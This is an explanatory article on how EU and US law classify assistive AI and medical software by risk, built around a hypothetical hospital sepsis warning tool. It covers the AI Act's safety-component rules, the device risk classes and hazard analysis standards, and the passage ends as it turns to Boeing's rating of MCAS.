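# When an Assistive AI Function Becomes Safety-Critical, and How Oversight Should Scale

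## Assistive AI, risk classes and the question of where "safety-critical" begins

An assistive AI function gives a person an output, such as a suggested diagnosis, a marked-up scan or a recommended dose, which that person should consider before anyone acts on it. A function is safety-critical if its failure or a wrong output can lead to death or serious injury, so an assistive function can also be safety-critical. Companies sell much of the AI in medicine, transport and industry as tools that only help a person decide or make a process run better, and lawmakers have often asked less of the makers of these tools than of the makers of systems that act by themselves. Medical device regulators have long had to ask whether this lighter treatment makes sense, and how much checks should tighten as more depends on a function. Since 2026, the answer has also depended on the wording of the EU's general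 law on AI.

### The "safety component" in EU law

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, reserves its fullest set of duties for "high-risk" systems. One way a system can qualify is through product law. An AI system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, such as a lift, a toy or a medical device, or a safety component of one, and EU law requires an outside body to assess that product before sale. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the definition of "safety component".

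Article 3(14) defines a part of a product as a safety component if it fulfils a safety function, or if its failure or malfunctioning endangers people's health and safety, or property. Both criteria were in the 2024 text. The amendment clarifies the first by adding that a part fulfils a safety function where its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety or property. The intended purpose ("intended use" in US law) is the use the maker states in the product's labelling, instructions and marketing.

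Two new paragraphs in Article 6 deal with assistive tools. Paragraph 1a excludes systems "solely used for non-safety related aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation" and related aims such as convenience and quality control. Paragraph 1b overrides this exclusion for any system "the failure or malfunctioning of which would endanger health and safety". For many products, a test based on purpose gives a different result from one based on the consequences of failure.

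Recital 7, part of the preamble that sets out the lawmakers' reasons, focuses mainly on purpose. Lawmakers thought the old definition unclear and feared that it would apply the high-risk label more widely than the risks justified. The recital lists user assistance and performance optimisation among the aims that are not safety functions. Its explanation of the change begins with "First" and covers safety functions, but no second point follows, so the recital does not explain the half of the definition about failure. Members of the European Parliament passed the text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57. The Parliament's summary, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), states the rule more plainly. A product whose AI only helps its user or makes the product run better escapes automatic high-risk duties, provided that a failure of the AI poses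 no risk to health or safety.

On paper, paragraph 1b takes precedence over paragraph 1a because of the word "notwithstanding". One could even argue that paragraph 1a adds nothing, since a system whose failure would hurt someone was never confined to "non-safety related aspects". Still, the two paragraphs together change where classification starts. The maker classifies its own system first, and market authorities can dispute the result later. A maker that calls a function assistive now starts outside the high-risk group and must then judge whether a failure would endanger anyone, even though it has an interest in the answer.

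In May 2026, between the political deal on the amendment and its adoption, the Commission published draft guidance on the same definition. The *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) call the safety-function test "intent based" and the failure test "consequences and risk based". The provider has a great deal of control over the outcome of the intent test, because the evidence is its own instructions, technical documents and promotional material. It has less control over the failure test, where the evidence includes the system's architecture and the ways it can fail.

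The Commission's examples include products that count as safety components under the failure test but not under the intent test. An AI system that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance is meant to save energy, which is not a safety function. It is still a safety component if the appliance's design means that a fault could produce carbon monoxide, an explosion or a fire. A system that only plans heating times around a family's habits is not a safety component, since the worst it can do is leave the house cold or the bill high. Lane assistance in a car is a safety component even if the maker offers it as a better driving experience, because an unexpected turn of the wheel can cause a collision. The same applies to a crop sprayer that saves chemicals, because it may fail to allow for people standing nearby.

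These cases are fairly easy because the machine acts on the world directly. Software that only advises a person is harder to classify. The European Commission counts incorrect outputs, including false negatives and false positives, as failures, but it also makes the test depend partly on "the degree of influence the AI system exercises" over a hazard. It is unclear how much influence advice has when a trained professional is free to ignore it, and neither new paragraph mentions the human. The draft also alternates between failures that "could" and failures that "would" endanger someone, and excludes merely theoretical possibilities, while Article 6(1b) uses "would". The choice of word might decide how a tool is classified if a person usually catches its errors. The guidance will not settle the question, because its opening chapter, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification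 on high-risk AI* (2026), states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

There is also a smaller gap, because Article 3(14) covers danger to property while paragraph 1b mentions only health and safety. On a literal reading, paragraph 1a could exclude an optimiser whose failure would wreck a machine but hurt nobody, and paragraph 1b would not bring it back in.

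Some critics think the definition should not be narrowed further. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026), written by two trade-union officials, warns that doing so could push AI-supported braking out of the high-risk group. Its example is a forklift truck whose emergency brake never engages because the system fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind a stack of boxes. Under the current text, that brake is a safety component both because of its purpose and because of the consequences if it fails. Ståhl and Romani's objection to the treatment of machinery is stronger. The amendment took machinery out of the part of the Act whose high-risk duties apply directly, and the Commission has until August 2028 to write matching safeguards into machinery law.

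The Regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, but the high-risk duties apply only from 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component*, an entry in a tracker of digital legislation, gives the 2028 date for the new paragraphs of Article 6. Recital 40 attributes the delay to missing technical standards and to national authorities that do not yet exist. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that two deadlines for the standards were missed and that only one standard has been published. High-risk systems already on sale when the duties start need not comply until their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

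High-risk status imposes duties on risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy, but it does not by itself require outside inspection. Some product laws let a maker assess its own product if it follows official standards. The amended Article 43 keeps that option if the maker also follows standards covering the AI Act's requirements. How much outside checking a product gets therefore still depends on the law of its sector and, in medicine, on its risk class under that law.

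### What each risk class triggers

The EU and the United States both sort medical devices into risk classes. A device's class determines how much checking it gets before sale ("premarket") and some of what its maker must do afterwards ("postmarket"). In the EU, the maker classifies the device itself under the 2017 Medical Devices Regulation, using rules that start from the device's intended purpose; Rule 11 covers software. An independent organisation called a notified body must then check any device in class IIa or above before it goes on sale. In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assigns classes by device type and reviews applications itself.

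| Class | Typical device | What it triggers before sale |
|---|---|---|
| EU I | Wheelchair, stethoscope | The maker declares that the device meets the law. A notified body looks only at special features, such as sterility or a measuring function |
| EU IIa | Hearing aid | A notified body audits the maker's quality system and reviews the technical file of a sample of devices, drawn from broad categories |
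| EU IIb | Ventilator, infusion pump | As for IIa, with a sample from each narrower group of devices; for most implants, every file |
| EU III | Heart valve, pacemaker | A notified body reviews the file of every device, including the clinical evidence |
| US I | Bandage, tongue depressor | General duties such as registration and quality control. Most types need no FDA review |
| US II | Infusion pump, much image-reading software | Usually FDA clearance, plus special controls for the device type |
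| US III | Heart valve, pacemaker | Usually FDA approval |

News reports often confuse FDA clearance with approval. The FDA clears a device when it finds it "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already lawfully on the market. Approval requires reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, and the maker normally has to supply clinical studies. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk and no predicate can take a third route, called De Novo, and may then serve as the predicate for later products. Because clearance rests on a comparison, how much it proves depends on what the FDA knew about the predicate. Some software goes through none of these routes, because US law excludes certain decision support software whose basis a professional can review.

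In the EU, a medical device's class now also affects whether its software has high-risk duties under the AI Act. Under guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group, a body of national experts (MDCG, 2025), medical AI is high-risk if it is a safety component or itself a device, and also needs an outside assessment by a notified body. The high-risk duties therefore apply to software in class IIa or above, but not to class I software, which the maker certifies alone. Misclassification, placing a product in a class that fits neither the legal criteria nor its real risk, can let a device avoid both the notified body's assessment and its AI Act duties.

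The EU's risk classes may soon change. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a reform of the device rules that would, according to Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*, loosen classification for certain devices and end fixed five-year recertification, among other changes. Parliament's health committee largely kept the proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, and Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026) reported on 25 November that the full Parliament would vote in December. The TÜV-Verband, the German association of testing bodies, objects. Its *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) warns that medical devices could be removed from the AI Act alongside the reform, and the association has since added that fewer independent checks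 may create new risks for patients. Its members earn their living from such checks, so the warning should be read with some caution, though not dismissed.

### An example: software that warns of sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It can kill within days or hours, early treatment improves the odds of survival, and its first signs resemble those of many other conditions. Suppose a company sells software that reads hospital patients' records (pulse, temperature, blood results, nurses' notes), calculates a risk score every hour, and warns staff when the score passes a threshold. A nurse or doctor then examines the patient and decides whether to take blood cultures and start antibiotics. Hospitals use similar software, which is a form of clinical decision support, meaning software that gives a health professional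 information or recommendations about a patient's care.

The company accurately describes its product as an aid to staff, but the software can still make two important kinds of error. It can warn about a patient who does not have sepsis, which takes up staff time and may lead to needless antibiotics. It can also fail to warn about a patient who does have sepsis, who may die as a result.

Missing warnings show why human review is not a simple safeguard. A doctor can examine and reject a false warning, but when the system gives no warning, staff can only catch the error by noticing the illness themselves. Automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions, can lead people to follow a wrong suggestion or to miss what the system did not flag. The second happens when a nurse thinks "the system would have warned me" and moves on to the next bed.

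Staff's opportunity to catch an error also depends on the autonomy level, meaning how far a function acts without a person deciding or approving each step. At increasing levels of autonomy, the same sepsis model could show a score that staff look up when they choose, interrupt them with a warning, fill in an antibiotic order that a doctor only has to sign, or send the order to the pharmacy itself. The calculation and its error rate might be identical at every level.

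Under the amended AI Act, the outcome depends on how the company sells the model. If it is sold as a separate product with a medical purpose, the software is itself a device. Its risk class then determines the outcome, and paragraphs 1a and 1b, which concern only safety components, do not apply. If a manufacturer builds the same model into a bedside monitor, the outcome depends on whether that part is a safety component. The manufacturer could argue that the part merely assists the user. The counterargument is that warning of a deadly illness reduces a risk to health, and that a missed warning endangers the patient however the feature is marketed. The counterargument seems stronger, at least for a version that interrupts staff with warnings they come to depend on, but it is weaker for a version that organizes blood results into a chart and leaves the rest to the doctor.

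### A way to compare the views

Arguments about assistive AI often run together several quantities that a simple equation can keep apart. It is this reference's own illustration, and no regulator uses it:

**expected harm = number of uses × error rate × share of errors not caught × harm per uncaught error**

The third term is one minus the catch rate. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that a person notices and corrects before they do harm. Suppose the sepsis software makes a million patient assessments and 1% are wrong, which gives 10,000 wrong outputs. If staff catch 90% of them, 1,000 get through. If staff catch 50%, 5,000 get through, and with no human check all 10,000 do. If one uncaught error in a hundred causes a death, the same software with the same accuracy leads to 10, 50 or 100 deaths.

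When staff catch nearly all errors, a small drop in their attention greatly increases the number they miss. If the catch rate falls from 90% to 80%, uncaught errors double from 1,000 to 2,000, whereas a fall from 50% to 40% increases them by only a fifth. A product that owes its good safety record to human checking is therefore more fragile than its record suggests.

The terms may also depend on each other. If an update halves the error rate to 0.5%, staff who see the software go wrong less often might relax and catch 70% of its errors instead of 90%. Uncaught errors would then rise from 1,000 to 1,500, although the software has improved. Only experiment and observation can show whether people really behave this way.

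The equation also leaves out benefits. Staff without software also miss sepsis, so a silent failure does harm, compared with having no software, only where staff would otherwise have noticed the patient's decline. An early warning may save someone, and a regulator who looked only at expected harm would end up banning useful tools. The equation's narrower use here is to compare five competing views about what should decide how strictly the law treats an assistive function. Each view puts a different part of the equation first.

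Some people would go by the maker's stated purpose, so they first consider which uses count. In their view, if a company says its sepsis software is for adults on general wards, it is responsible for those uses, and a hospital that tries the software on newborns has gone outside them. Others first consider how much harm each uncaught error could do. For them, labeling the software as assistive changes little, because a missed case of sepsis can kill the patient.

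A third group focuses on the share of errors not caught. They consider lighter rules fair if the doctor can independently review the basis for the warning, so that the decision does not rest mainly on the software. The fourth view grades autonomy and consequence together, which amounts to multiplying the last two terms. A score that staff look up and an order that goes straight to the pharmacy would then face different rules even if the same model produced both, because people have less chance to step in before the order takes effect.

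The fifth view starts from the error rate in real hospitals. Its supporters doubt that anyone can know this rate accurately before sale, when the software has been tried only on test data, and they would accept lighter approval in exchange for stronger supervision in use. They also have reason to monitor the number of uses, which can grow from a thousand to a million without any change to the product. Use can also spread beyond the original purpose to patients and decisions that nobody assessed, which is known as function creep.

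## The view that the maker's stated purpose should decide

People who would class devices by intended purpose point out that a regulator has to assign a risk class before anyone has used the device on a ward. At that point nobody knows how often staff will catch the software's mistakes, how much they will come to depend on it, or which patients hospitals will try it on. The regulator does have the maker's written account of what the product is for.

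### The case for starting from purpose

An error rate means little until someone specifies the patients and the decision. The hypothetical sepsis software might be right 99% of the time on adults in general wards and much less often on newborns, whose normal pulse and breathing rates are different. A stated purpose specifies the patients, the users and the decision the software should support. A notified body can then ask for test data on that combination, and the maker knows before it starts how much evidence it will have to produce. Neither could plan for this if the software's class depended on how hospitals later used it.

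Regulating by stated purpose also puts the duties on the party that can carry them out. The maker sets the alarm threshold, writes the instructions and decides what to claim in the brochure, but it does not staff the wards. This approach gives the maker a reason to claim only what it can prove, because further claims can bring further checks.

A kitchen scale can also be used to weigh out a drug, and a spreadsheet to calculate the dose, and a mistake with either could kill a patient. If a product's class depended on its worst possible use, both would be in the same class as pacemakers. Those who think the maker's stated purpose should decide would blame the user for such mistakes, which seems right, at least where the maker did nothing to encourage the unusual use.

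This is close to the official position of device regulators. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the planned reform of the EU's device rules, describes the risk classes as depending on a device's intended purpose and inherent risks. The fullest statement is *Software as a Medical Device* (2014), usually known by its document number, N12, from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators from around the world. According to National Law Review's *Steps toward more harmonized regulation*, an FDA official led the working group. Its members included regulators from Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, France, Japan and Sweden, as well as industry associations and some companies, so makers helped to write a framework that relies on their own statements.

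The regulators had their own reason to accept it. The group listed sixteen factors that can raise or lower the danger to patients, including how far users depend on the output, whether they can detect a wrong one, and how good the clinical evidence is. It concluded that only some of these can be determined from the intended use, and it condensed those into two: the role the output plays in a decision and the patient's condition. The others still matter for how a maker manages risk, but they do not change the category, so the rate at which users catch wrong outputs officially has no effect on it.

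### The 2014 matrix

N12 covers software that has a medical purpose of its own and is not part of a piece of hardware. It distinguishes three roles. Software treats or diagnoses if someone will use its output immediately or soon to give a therapy or detect a disease. It drives clinical management if its output guides the next test or treatment, for instance by aiding a diagnosis, sorting patients by urgency or identifying early signs of a disease. It informs clinical management if it sets out options or gathers information and its output will not trigger immediate or near-term action.

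The patient's situation is critical if accurate or timely action is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or another serious decline. Life-threatening diseases and fragile groups of patients belong here. A serious situation typically involves a disease that progresses moderately, is often curable and does not normally demand urgent action. In a non-serious one the disease is slow and predictable, and minor treatment is enough. Each combination has a category, from I (lowest impact) to IV (highest):

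| Patient's situation | Output informs care | Output drives care | Output treats or diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | II | III | IV |
| Serious | I | II | III |
| Non-serious | I | I | II |

These are not EU classes. The EU's top class is III, so its nearest equivalent in N12 is category IV.

Two products for the same disease can fall into different categories. Software that analyses a skin lesion and identifies it as malignant or benign is in category IV. Software that photographs the lesion and tracks its growth, to supplement the information a doctor uses for diagnosis, is in category III. If a maker names several situations, the highest category applies. A maker that changes the stated purpose has to reassess the category.

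N12's two factors leave out the user's ability to catch errors, but its definitions partly account for it. A situation counts as serious partly because there is time to notice a wrong recommendation, whereas urgency in a critical situation may affect the user's ability to reflect. Software that lay people use in a serious situation without professional support moves up to the critical row. The matrix therefore uses the maker's description to estimate two terms of the earlier equation, the harm per error and the share of errors not caught.

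The estimates can be rough. N12 puts an app that calculates insulin doses in category II, because it aids treatment of diabetes, a condition that does not normally need urgent action. But an insulin overdose can kill within hours. The rows describe how ill the patient is before the software is used, which is not always a good guide to the harm a wrong output could do.

IMDRF presented N12 as a "possible framework" and said it had no regulatory force. A follow-up, N81 (IMDRF, 2025), covers how to describe a device's features and connect them to software-specific risks. The N12 matrix matters mainly because EU officials have twice tried to fit European law to it.

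### Rule 11 now, and the Commission's rewrite

*A forensic dissection of revised classification Rule 11*, by the law firm Bristows, quotes the main part of the current rule. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa. It is in class IIb if such a decision could lead to surgery or a serious decline in someone's health, and in class III if the decision could lead to death or irreversible decline. Under a second part of the rule, software that monitors bodily processes is in class IIa, or in class IIb if a change in vital signs could mean immediate danger. All other software is in class I.

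Rule 11 does not use the words "inform" or "drive". Read literally, its main part classifies software more by what a decision could do to the patient than by the software's role. MDCG 2019-11, guidance that the Medical Device Coordination Group issued in 2019 and revised in 2025, introduced the role by mapping Rule 11 onto the N12 matrix. In that mapping, software that drives care in a critical situation is class IIb, software that only informs it is class IIa, and no cell is class I. The guidance is not binding, but makers and notified bodies use it.

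*Radical simplification of the MDR and IVDR*, by the German law firm Gleiss Lutz, describes Rule 11 as heavily criticised because virtually no medical software ends up in class I. The Commission responded with a rewrite in December 2025. Nada Alkhayat, a policy officer at the Commission, told a conference that the rewrite aimed to match N12 and to stop software with little effect on patients from being placed in high classes (Al-Faruque, 2026, *EU Commission MDR/IVDR includes changes to medical device software classification*). She added that it was "very complicated to take a matrix and try to turn it into words".

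The result shows how complicated. In the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation* (2025), software whose output confers a clinical benefit and serves a medical purpose such as diagnosis or treatment starts in class I. Three exceptions then raise it:

- Class III, if the output is for a disease or condition in a critical situation with a risk of death or irreversible decline.
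- Class IIb, if it is for one in a serious situation with a risk of serious decline or surgery, or if it drives clinical management in a critical situation.
- Class IIa, if it is for one in a non-serious situation, if it drives clinical management in a serious situation, or if it informs clinical management in a critical or serious one.

GAIA, a Hamburg medical software company, placed these lines on the N12 grid in a letter to Germany's health ministry, *Urgent technical adjustment to MDR Annex VIII, Rule 11* (2026). The table below follows GAIA's reading. Brackets show the class that N12 would imply if its categories I to IV corresponded to the EU's classes I, IIa, IIb and III.

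| Patient's situation | Output informs care | Output drives care | Output treats or diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IIa | IIb | III |
| Serious | IIa (N12: I) | IIa | IIb |
| Non-serious | IIa (N12: I) | IIa (N12: I) | IIa |

Six of the nine cells in the rewrite match N12. The other three, which make up N12's entire lowest category, are one class stricter in the rewrite. The rewrite's grid is also identical to the one in MDCG 2019-11. On this reading, the Commission meant to loosen the rule but has proposed writing the existing guidance into law.

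The three mismatches do not all have the same cause. The text explicitly assigns software that informs care in a serious situation to class IIa, which may have been deliberate or a mistake made while compressing a table into a sentence. The mismatches in the two non-serious cells result from an omission, because the line for class IIa mentions non-serious situations without specifying a role and so covers every role.

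The line for class III has the same gap. Read alone, it covers any output for a patient in a critical situation where there is a risk of death, even output that only informs. The later lines are plainly meant to give such software a lower class. But under the Medical Devices Regulation, the strictest applicable part of a rule applies, and the rewrite doesn't change that. A cautious notified body could therefore argue for class III across the whole critical row. GAIA would add "treat or diagnose" to all three lines and remove informing in a serious situation from the last, which would restore N12's pattern exactly. GAIA makes digital therapies and would gain from a larger class I, but its reading of the grammar looks sound.

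Other readers disagree about which classes the new text would produce. In *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025), Baker McKenzie expects some software to move to a lower class, whereas Gleiss Lutz warns that class I could still contain almost no software. The rewritten rule also uses N12's terms without its definitions. In *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software*, the trade association COCIR calls "inform" and "drive" too open to interpretation and would replace the distinction with a test of professional oversight.

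This is still a proposal. In a progress note, the Council of the EU (2026), where national governments sit, named the Parliament's public health committee as the lead committee, with the German member Oliver Schenk steering the text. According to the note, Parliament aimed to vote on its position in early 2027, so the December vote that Redacción Médica reported would be ahead of that timetable. Parliament and Council must then agree on a joint text. The Council also reported that the proposal came without an impact assessment, on the ground that the main features of the law would stay the same. But a rule that reverses the starting class is not obviously a minor change for software makers.

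### What the class decides under the AI Act

For medical software that uses AI, the choice of class also affects whether the AI Act's high-risk duties apply. Under the MDCG's AI guidance, these duties start at class IIa, so moving software from IIb to IIa changes nothing under the Act, but moving it from IIa to I ends both the high-risk duties and the outside assessment.

The "inform in a serious situation" cell therefore matters more to a maker than one step on a four-step scale would suggest. Under the grid in MDCG 2019-11, and on GAIA's reading of the rewrite, an AI product in that cell must meet the requirements of both laws. If the EU followed N12 exactly, neither that product nor AI products in the two non-serious cells would need a notified body or have high-risk duties.

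The December 2025 proposal would have made the class matter much less here. The AI Act's high-risk duties apply directly to products under the laws listed in Section A of Annex I, but the Act exempts products under the laws in Section B from most of those duties. The Commission wanted to move medical devices from Section A to Section B. The reason given in the proposal's recital, which the European doctors' organisation CPME (2026) reproduces in its suggested amendments, was to prevent overlap between the AI Act and the device rules. The Commission would have had to take the Act's requirements into account when it wrote more detailed device rules, but until it did so, a maker of class III diagnostic AI would have had few duties under the Act.

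Parliament preferred another way to avoid duplicate work. It kept the high-risk requirements for medical devices and wanted notified bodies to check them during the ordinary device assessment, according to *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, by the industry association MedTech Europe. The association welcomed this, which is some evidence that makers objected more to duplicate procedures than to the requirements themselves.

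The Parliament and the Council settled the matter, at least for a time, in their 7 May 2026 deal on the AI Act amendments. Gleiss Lutz reports that they agreed to leave medical devices in Section A and, in exchange, to give the Commission the power to limit the AI Act's application where device law already gives equivalent protection. The class therefore still determines whether the high-risk duties apply, although the Commission could later lift some of them. The TÜV-Verband has warned that the device reform might yet take medical devices out of the Act, so at least one interested party seems to consider the question open.

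### One sepsis model, three descriptions

Sepsis belongs in N12's critical row, because it threatens life and a delay of hours can matter. The column depends on how the company describes its product. Suppose its staff draft three versions of the opening sentence in the instructions:

1. The software brings together vital signs and test results so that staff can review a patient's risk of sepsis.
2. The software identifies early signs of sepsis and prompts staff to examine the patient.
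3. The software detects sepsis so that treatment can begin at once.

Under version 1, the software informs clinical management, which places it in category II in N12 and class IIa under the rewritten Rule 11. Under version 2 it drives clinical management (category III, class IIb), and under version 3 it diagnoses (category IV, class III). The code, the error rate and the patients are the same in all three. The current Rule 11, read literally, would give the wording less weight, because a decision about sepsis can end in death whatever purpose the company states. That points to class III for all three versions, but makers can use MDCG 2019-11 to argue for the lower classes.

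A notified body reviews every file in class III but only a sample in IIa and IIb. The Commission's proposal would shrink the difference between IIa and IIb, because the notified body would examine a representative device in either class, with slightly less paperwork for IIa. Makers of class IIb devices would update their safety reports every two years, and makers of IIa devices only when necessary. After the reform, a company would therefore gain most by leaving the word "detects" out of its stated purpose.

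N12's definitions do limit the choice. Informing means that the output will not trigger an immediate or near-term action, but a warning that interrupts a nurse is meant to trigger one. N12 also explicitly lists identifying early signs of a disease under driving. A company that uses sentence 1 to sell the version that interrupts has therefore described it wrongly, though the same sentence would be fair for a version that only fills in a chart.

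Yet N12's own examples make the distinction less clear. One is software that takes data from sensors worn by elderly patients with several chronic illnesses, identifies a racing heart or signs of a respiratory infection, and passes this on to caregivers. That sounds like identifying early signs of disease in a fragile group, but N12 treats it as informing in a serious situation and puts it in category I, the lowest. The sepsis company could cite this example to argue for a lower category.

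### Can makers choose their own class?

The obvious objection is that relying on the maker's stated purpose lets the maker decide how much oversight its product gets. The maker doesn't have to lie to do this. When two descriptions are both defensible, a company has a strong incentive to use the one that brings lower compliance costs, and its competitors will feel pressure to do the same.

Regulators do not let a disclaimer alone decide a device's purpose. N12 defines intended purpose as the maker's "objective intent", as reflected in the maker's specifications, instructions and other information. The definition in the Medical Devices Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), covers promotional and sales material as well as the label. Makers may not suggest uses beyond the purpose for which the device passed its assessment. If the sepsis company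 prints "supports review" in the manual and "catches sepsis hours earlier" on its stand at a trade fair, an authority can hold it to the trade-fair claim.

Competition can also discourage companies from understating a product's purpose to get a lower regulatory class. A company that describes its product as a chart has to sell it as one, and hospitals that want an alarm will not pay much for a chart. This pressure probably varies in strength. It could weaken if an enthusiastic hospital published a study that promoted the product's use as an alarm, because the company would not have to promote that use itself.

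A further reply is that the Regulation requires makers to manage the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse. The sepsis company therefore cannot ignore the likelihood that busy staff will treat a high score as a diagnosis, and it may have to redesign the screen or add a warning. But this duty applies in every class and does not move the product into a higher one. It answers the complaint that makers can disclaim all responsibility for predictable mistakes, but not the complaint that they can choose how closely anyone checks their products.

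MDCG 2019-11 helps by giving both sides a common grid, which makes an eccentric reading of "inform" harder to defend. Much still depends on whether a reviewer reads the description. For class IIa and above, a notified body can question the maker's choice before sale. If a company's wording puts its product in class I, no notified body reviews that choice, and a national authority may look only after something has gone wrong. Wording therefore matters most in the few cells that N12 would assign to class I, where the fewest people check it.

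All of these safeguards check what the maker states in one place against what it states or plans elsewhere. Suppose the sepsis company is scrupulous. It sells the software as a source of information, its brochure matches its manual, and the score appears as a small coloured mark beside the patient's name. A year later, the night staff have learned that the mark is usually right, and they look in less often on patients without one. The company has misled nobody and the software is correctly classified, but a missing mark can now do as much harm as a failed alarm.

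## The view that the consequences of failure should decide

A safety engineer would ask what happens to a patient on a night when that coloured mark should appear and doesn't. On this view, the amount of checking should depend on how much harm could follow if the output is wrong, missing or late, whether the company calls its software a chart, an aid or an alarm. Article 6(1b) of the AI Act, which covers any system whose failure would endanger health and safety, reflects the same reasoning.

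The main argument for this view is that patients are harmed when a product fails, but its stated purpose describes only what it does when it works. The gas appliance's energy-saving software has a harmless purpose, yet its failure can be fatal because it causes a build-up of carbon monoxide. A test based on the consequences of failure is also harder to avoid through careful wording. The sepsis company can delete the word "detects" from its manual, but that won't make an untreated infection any less dangerous.

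### From a wrong output to an injury

Engineers call the method hazard analysis, and makers of medical devices usually follow the international standard ISO 14971. It defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation as one that exposes people to a hazard. Harm is the injury or damage itself, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The standard keeps these terms apart because an error hurts nobody until other events have followed it. For the sepsis software, one such chain might be:

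1. A laboratory changes the format of its blood results, and the software treats them as missing.
2. The software calculates too low a score and shows no mark.
3. A nurse sees no mark and puts off examining the patient, who now has sepsis that nobody is looking for. This is the hazardous situation.
4. The infection spreads, and the patient's organs fail.

The analyst estimates how often events will reach step 3 and how often step 3 will lead to step 4, then multiplies the two. If the hazardous situation arises in one hospital stay in 10,000, and one in five of those patients suffers serious harm, the risk is one serious injury in 50,000 stays. The company compares this with its own criteria for acceptable risk, because ISO 14971 does not prescribe a number.

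If the risk is too high, the company must reduce it, and the standard ranks the ways of doing so. A safer design comes first, such as software that accepts both formats. Protective measures come next, such as a message that a blood result is missing. Warnings in the manual and staff training come last. The company must check that each measure works and revisit the analysis when experience after sale contradicts it.

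The method takes the maker's stated purpose into account, since the analysis begins with the intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. But the result depends on what the analyst finds further along the chain.

### How safeguards outside the software count

A second standard, IEC 62304, covers how companies develop medical software. The version amended in 2015 has three safety classes, which determine how thoroughly a company must design, document and test its code. These classes are separate from the legal risk classes. Software counts as class C, the highest, until the company justifies a lower one.

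To assign a class, the company first assumes that the software will fail. It sets the probability of failure at 1, because nobody can reliably predict how often a flaw in the code will show itself. For AI this is hardly pessimistic, since a model that is right 99% of the time is certain to be wrong sooner or later. The company then considers what safeguards outside the software would do about the failure:

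- Class A: the software cannot contribute to a hazardous situation, or the outside safeguards make the risk acceptable.
- Class B: the risk remains unacceptable, but the worst likely result is an injury that is not serious.
- Class C: the risk remains unacceptable, and the result could be death or serious injury.

A safeguard can be a piece of hardware (such as a valve that limits a pump's flow), a separate program, or a health care procedure. The sepsis company could point out that nurses measure every patient's pulse and temperature every four hours and would notice the illness anyway. If that makes the risk acceptable, the software drops from class C to class A. It skips class B because the nurses' rounds make unnoticed sepsis rarer but no less deadly. A single assumption about staff could remove much of the required design and testing work.

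Aviation uses five design assurance levels, based on the worst effect a failure could have on the aircraft and the people in it. The usual limits on how often such a failure may occur become stricter as the effect gets worse.

| Effect of the failure | Assurance level | Usual limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: the aircraft is likely to crash | A | 1 in a billion |
| Hazardous: a large loss of safety margin, perhaps a few deaths | B | 1 in 10 million |
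| Major: harder to control, or much more work for the crew | C | 1 in 100,000 |
| Minor: a slight nuisance | D | 1 in 1,000 |
| None | E | No limit |

Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, level A code must meet 71 objectives and level D code 26. This scale is finer than the medical one, but it also depends on people, since what the pilots do next may determine whether a failure is "major" or "catastrophic".

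### Three ways for the sepsis software to fail

A hazard analysis has to be more specific than "the software gives a wrong output", because different errors harm patients in different ways. The analyst also has to compare the outcome of each error with what would have happened without the software.

Most of the harm from a false alarm would not have happened without the software. Nobody would have interrupted the nurse, and the patient would probably not have received antibiotics, which can cause allergic reactions. One false alarm rarely kills anyone, but after a hundred, staff may ignore a real one.

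The comparison is harder for missed cases. Suppose 1,000 patients develop sepsis, and staff working alone would recognise 700 of them in time. The software flags 800 in time and misses 200, and staff act on every warning. If the missed cases are no harder to spot than the rest, staff who stayed as alert as before would find 140 of the 200. If they have come to rely on the software and find only 100, then 40 patients are worse off because the hospital bought it. Staff and software together still recognise 900 patients in time, instead of 700. An analyst who judged the software by its failures would concentrate on the 40, even though the software helps patients overall.

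A warning that comes three hours late can still help a patient whom nobody would have examined before morning, but it can harm one whose nurse would have called a doctor within the hour and instead waited for the software. The analysis therefore has to consider when warnings arrive, and a test that only counts correct and incorrect scores would miss this problem.

Raising the alarm threshold produces fewer false alarms but more missed and late cases. A company that rated only the most visible error, the false alarm, could conclude that its software was fairly harmless.

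### How Boeing rated MCAS

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a flight-control function on the Boeing 737 MAX, contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. MCAS followed fixed rules and was not AI. It also had more autonomy than a sepsis warning, because it moved part of the aircraft without waiting for a pilot's approval. But Boeing rated the severity of an MCAS failure on the assumption that a trained professional would correct it, and people often make the same assumption about assistive AI.

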